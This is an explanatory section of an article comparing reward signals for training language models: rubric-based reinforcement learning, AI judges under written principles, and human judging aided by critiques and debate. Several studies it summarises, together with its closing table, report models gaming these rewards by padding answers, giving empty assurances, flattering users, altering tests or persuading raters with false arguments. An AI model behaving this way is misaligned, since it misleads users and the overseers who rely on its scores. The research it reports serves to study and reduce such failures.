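| **Score** | | **0.38 or 0.51** | **0.49** |

A strict judge gives the detailed answer 0.38. A judge that accepts half of the fourth criterion gives it 0.51, so it beats an answer with the correct dose even though it recommends five times the safe dose. The developer could prevent this by giving the dose far more weight, but would have to notice the problem first.

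A judge can also read the whole rubric and give the response a single score from 1 to 10, instead of adding up weights. This version worked best for Gunjal and colleagues.

#### How much rubrics help

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, which grades medical answers against criteria that physicians wrote.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
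|---|---|
| The prompt and response only | 23.9% |
| Also a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone added about 8 points, as did a rubric alone, and a rubric built from a reference answer added 12. The judge evidently does better when its input shows what a good answer contains, whether through a reference answer or a rubric.

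HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so these policies' training resembled the test. The gains were smaller on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where rubrics improved results by up to a relative 7% over a judge that only gave a score. Rubrics can also complement verifiable rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study that used verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended ones, and got better results than with either alone.

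#### When the judge gives undeserved credit

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 at regular intervals during training to check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met.

When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, all three models rejected 39% of the new credits on medical questions early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was the one in the bicarbonate example, where the judge gives credit for a two-part criterion when the response meets only one part.

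A stronger judge helps, but developers have to run it on every response. *Rubric Dropout* reports that its stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost at least 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so the researchers could afford it only for occasional checks.

Judges also give credit for reassurance. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls this "vacuous credit" when empty assurances or generic safety advice get high marks even though the required content is missing. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the judge gave responses credit for claiming to be correct, and scores fell when it had to quote supporting text for each criterion. The rubric was meant to prevent a pleasant manner from being rewarded in place of substance, but the language model applying it made the same mistake as a hurried human rater.

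#### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a problem that better judging doesn't fix. They asked the three frontier models to compare the original model's responses with those of the medical policy trained with the stronger judge. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they weren't.

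On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Criteria that reward a response for including something made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, so the policy could raise its score by adding material. Rubric writers can list what a good answer should include much more easily than they can list every way it might mislead.

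The judges were all language models, and the large fall in conciseness suggests they may simply have disliked long answers. The fall in correctness is harder to explain that way. The same policy's HealthBench score rose until the end of training, so a gain on HealthBench, including the one Gunjal and colleagues report, doesn't prove responses improved overall.

*Rubric Dropout* offers a partial remedy by ignoring a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single trick works every time. On science questions, ignoring about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. Scores still fell 16 points from their peak, compared with 22 without the remedy. The method makes the rubric harder to exploit, but it can't supply criteria that the rubric lacks.

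### Giving an AI judge written principles

Rubrics usually rely on an AI judge to apply criteria written for one prompt. Anthropic had introduced a more general form of AI feedback in 2022, called constitutional AI:

1. People write a short list of principles, such as avoiding harmful advice.
2. The model criticises and rewrites its own responses in light of the principles, and developers train it on the rewritten versions.
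3. A model compares pairs of responses and chooses the one that fits a principle better.
4. A reward model learns from these choices, and reinforcement learning proceeds as in RLHF.

Researchers call the last two steps reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Liang and colleagues cite evidence that RLAIF performs about as well as RLHF. An AI judge costs less than a person, applies the same wording to every pair, and can read a 5,000-token passage, which a rater can't do in three minutes.

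#### A legal example

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) used AI feedback with explicit criteria to judge answers to questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Four language models answered each question using ten supplied passages, which sometimes lacked the evidence needed. GPT-OSS-120B then labelled whether each response attempted an answer, stayed faithful to the passages, was correct and was complete.

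A fixed rule turned the labels into preferences. If the passages lacked the evidence for an answer, a response that declined to answer beat one that tried. Otherwise, the rule compared the four labels in order, and the first difference decided the preference. A human rater might well have preferred a confident answer to an honest refusal, but the rule did not take confidence into account.

Reward models trained on data of this kind, combined with more general examples, improved by up to 25.6 percentage points on the researchers' legal benchmark. But GPT-OSS-120B had also labelled that benchmark, so part of the gain could come from matching that model's labelling patterns more closely. An improvement of 16.2 points on a separate set of questions about US housing law is more reassuring. Results also depended on correcting an imbalance in the length of the paired responses, so the length problem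 persisted without human raters.

Other AI judges rarely contradicted GPT-OSS-120B. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs from those judges' labels, 91.7% kept the same winner and 1.2% reversed. The labels are therefore reliable but not necessarily valid, since language models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes.

#### What the judge brings with it

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI judge's score as a sum:

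$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real quality, $\varepsilon$ is random error, and $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, including biases toward responses that are long, agree with the user, or assert their own quality. As with human ratings, averaging many judgements removes $\varepsilon$ but not $B$.

A judge trained on human ratings may have picked up some of these biases by learning to favour whatever the raters found agreeable. A developer who replaces raters with that judge would then still be relying indirectly on the raters' preferences.

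#### Rubrics that reward support

Principles can introduce a bias towards agreement even when nobody intends one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this in a study separate from their analysis of human preference data. They started with 3,602 values that a language model might express, such as empathy, and deliberately chose 20 that seemed likely to lead an AI judge to favour sycophantic responses.

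Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each value from instructions that didn't mention sycophancy. But several rubrics defined their value as a form of agreement. The one for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a paired rubric that rewarded its opposite.

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, against each rubric for 1,000 steps. They then measured how often it agreed with users who needed correction:

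| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasised the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Suppressed the value | 36.93% |

The gap between emphasising and suppressing the values was 2.95 percentage points. It appeared for all 20 values and had grown steadily during training, from 0.34 points at step 10. Supportiveness produced the largest gap, at 5.98 points.

The consistency is less impressive because the researchers chose the values to produce the effect. When they picked 20 values at random, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. About a third of the 2.95 points came from the suppressing rubrics reducing agreement below the neutral level. The model agreed inappropriately more than a third of the time under every rubric.

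The experiment is good evidence that a kind-sounding principle can push a model towards flattery. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice, and the effect might differ in a larger model or a longer run. Wording seems to matter a lot, since a rubric could define support as helping someone face an unwelcome fact.

### Helping people to judge

With critiques and debate, a person still rates the answers, but AI helps. One model lists the flaws in another model's answer, or two models argue for opposing answers. The person reads the critique or debate before giving a rating, and developers train on the rating as usual. This is meant to help people notice errors they wouldn't have time to find alone.

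Early results on critiques were encouraging. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. In 2024, OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the same code, but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer of these false bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

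OpenAI's reviewers also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors. These preferences are ratings too, and have the same weaknesses. OpenAI trained CriticGPT with RLHF, so it could have learned to write critiques that sounded right to the people rating them.

Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 using QuALITY, the set of reading questions on which Wen and colleagues' raters did badly. Two models were each assigned a different answer and argued for it with quotations from a passage the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the possible answers.

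Some of that improvement came from the quotations, which gave judges evidence that the comparison group lacked, but an opponent does seem to add something beyond information. In a 2025 study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change after either two AI models argued opposite sides or one AI model advised them. Debate improved accuracy by up to about 10 percentage points compared with the single adviser.

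These experiments suggest that help of this kind improves human accuracy when a question has a known answer and the evidence is available to quote. They are less informative about a personal quarrel, where both debaters would have only the user's version of events and could not supply what it leaves out.

Training a model on debate results would also reward it for winning. Honest arguments have an advantage if an opponent can expose a falsehood and the judge understands the objection. If the objection is too technical, or the judge already believes the falsehood, the more persuasive debater can win while being wrong.

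### The alternatives compared

| | What the reward measures | Where it applies | Main cost | How a model can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback after the outcome | Satisfaction with a real or simulated result | Decisions with results that someone can observe or simulate | Waiting for results, or building a credible simulation | Steering users towards choices that look good in the simulation |
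| Verifiable rewards | Whether an answer passes an automatic check | Maths, code and questions with known answers | Writing thorough tests, after which each check is cheap | Guessing, memorising test inputs or altering the tests |
| Rubrics | The share of listed criteria that a judge marks as met | Open-ended tasks where people can describe a good answer | Writing criteria for each prompt and paying for a strong judge | Adding material that earns credit, or offering empty assurances |
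| AI feedback under principles | How well a response fits the principles, according to an AI judge | Most writing and conversation | Little per judgement, but experts must check the judge | Appealing to the judge's taste for length, agreement or confidence |
| Critiques and debate | A person's judgement after AI help | Tasks where someone can point to the evidence | Human time as well as extra model output | Persuading the rater with a false criticism or argument |

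People still decide what counts as success in every row. They choose which outcomes to simulate, which tests a program must pass, what goes into a rubric and which principles a judge applies. Even when a language model writes the rubric, somebody chose the model's instructions and the reference answer. A developer who thinks a good chatbot should never upset anyone can write that into a principle, and the chatbot will learn it without any human ratings.
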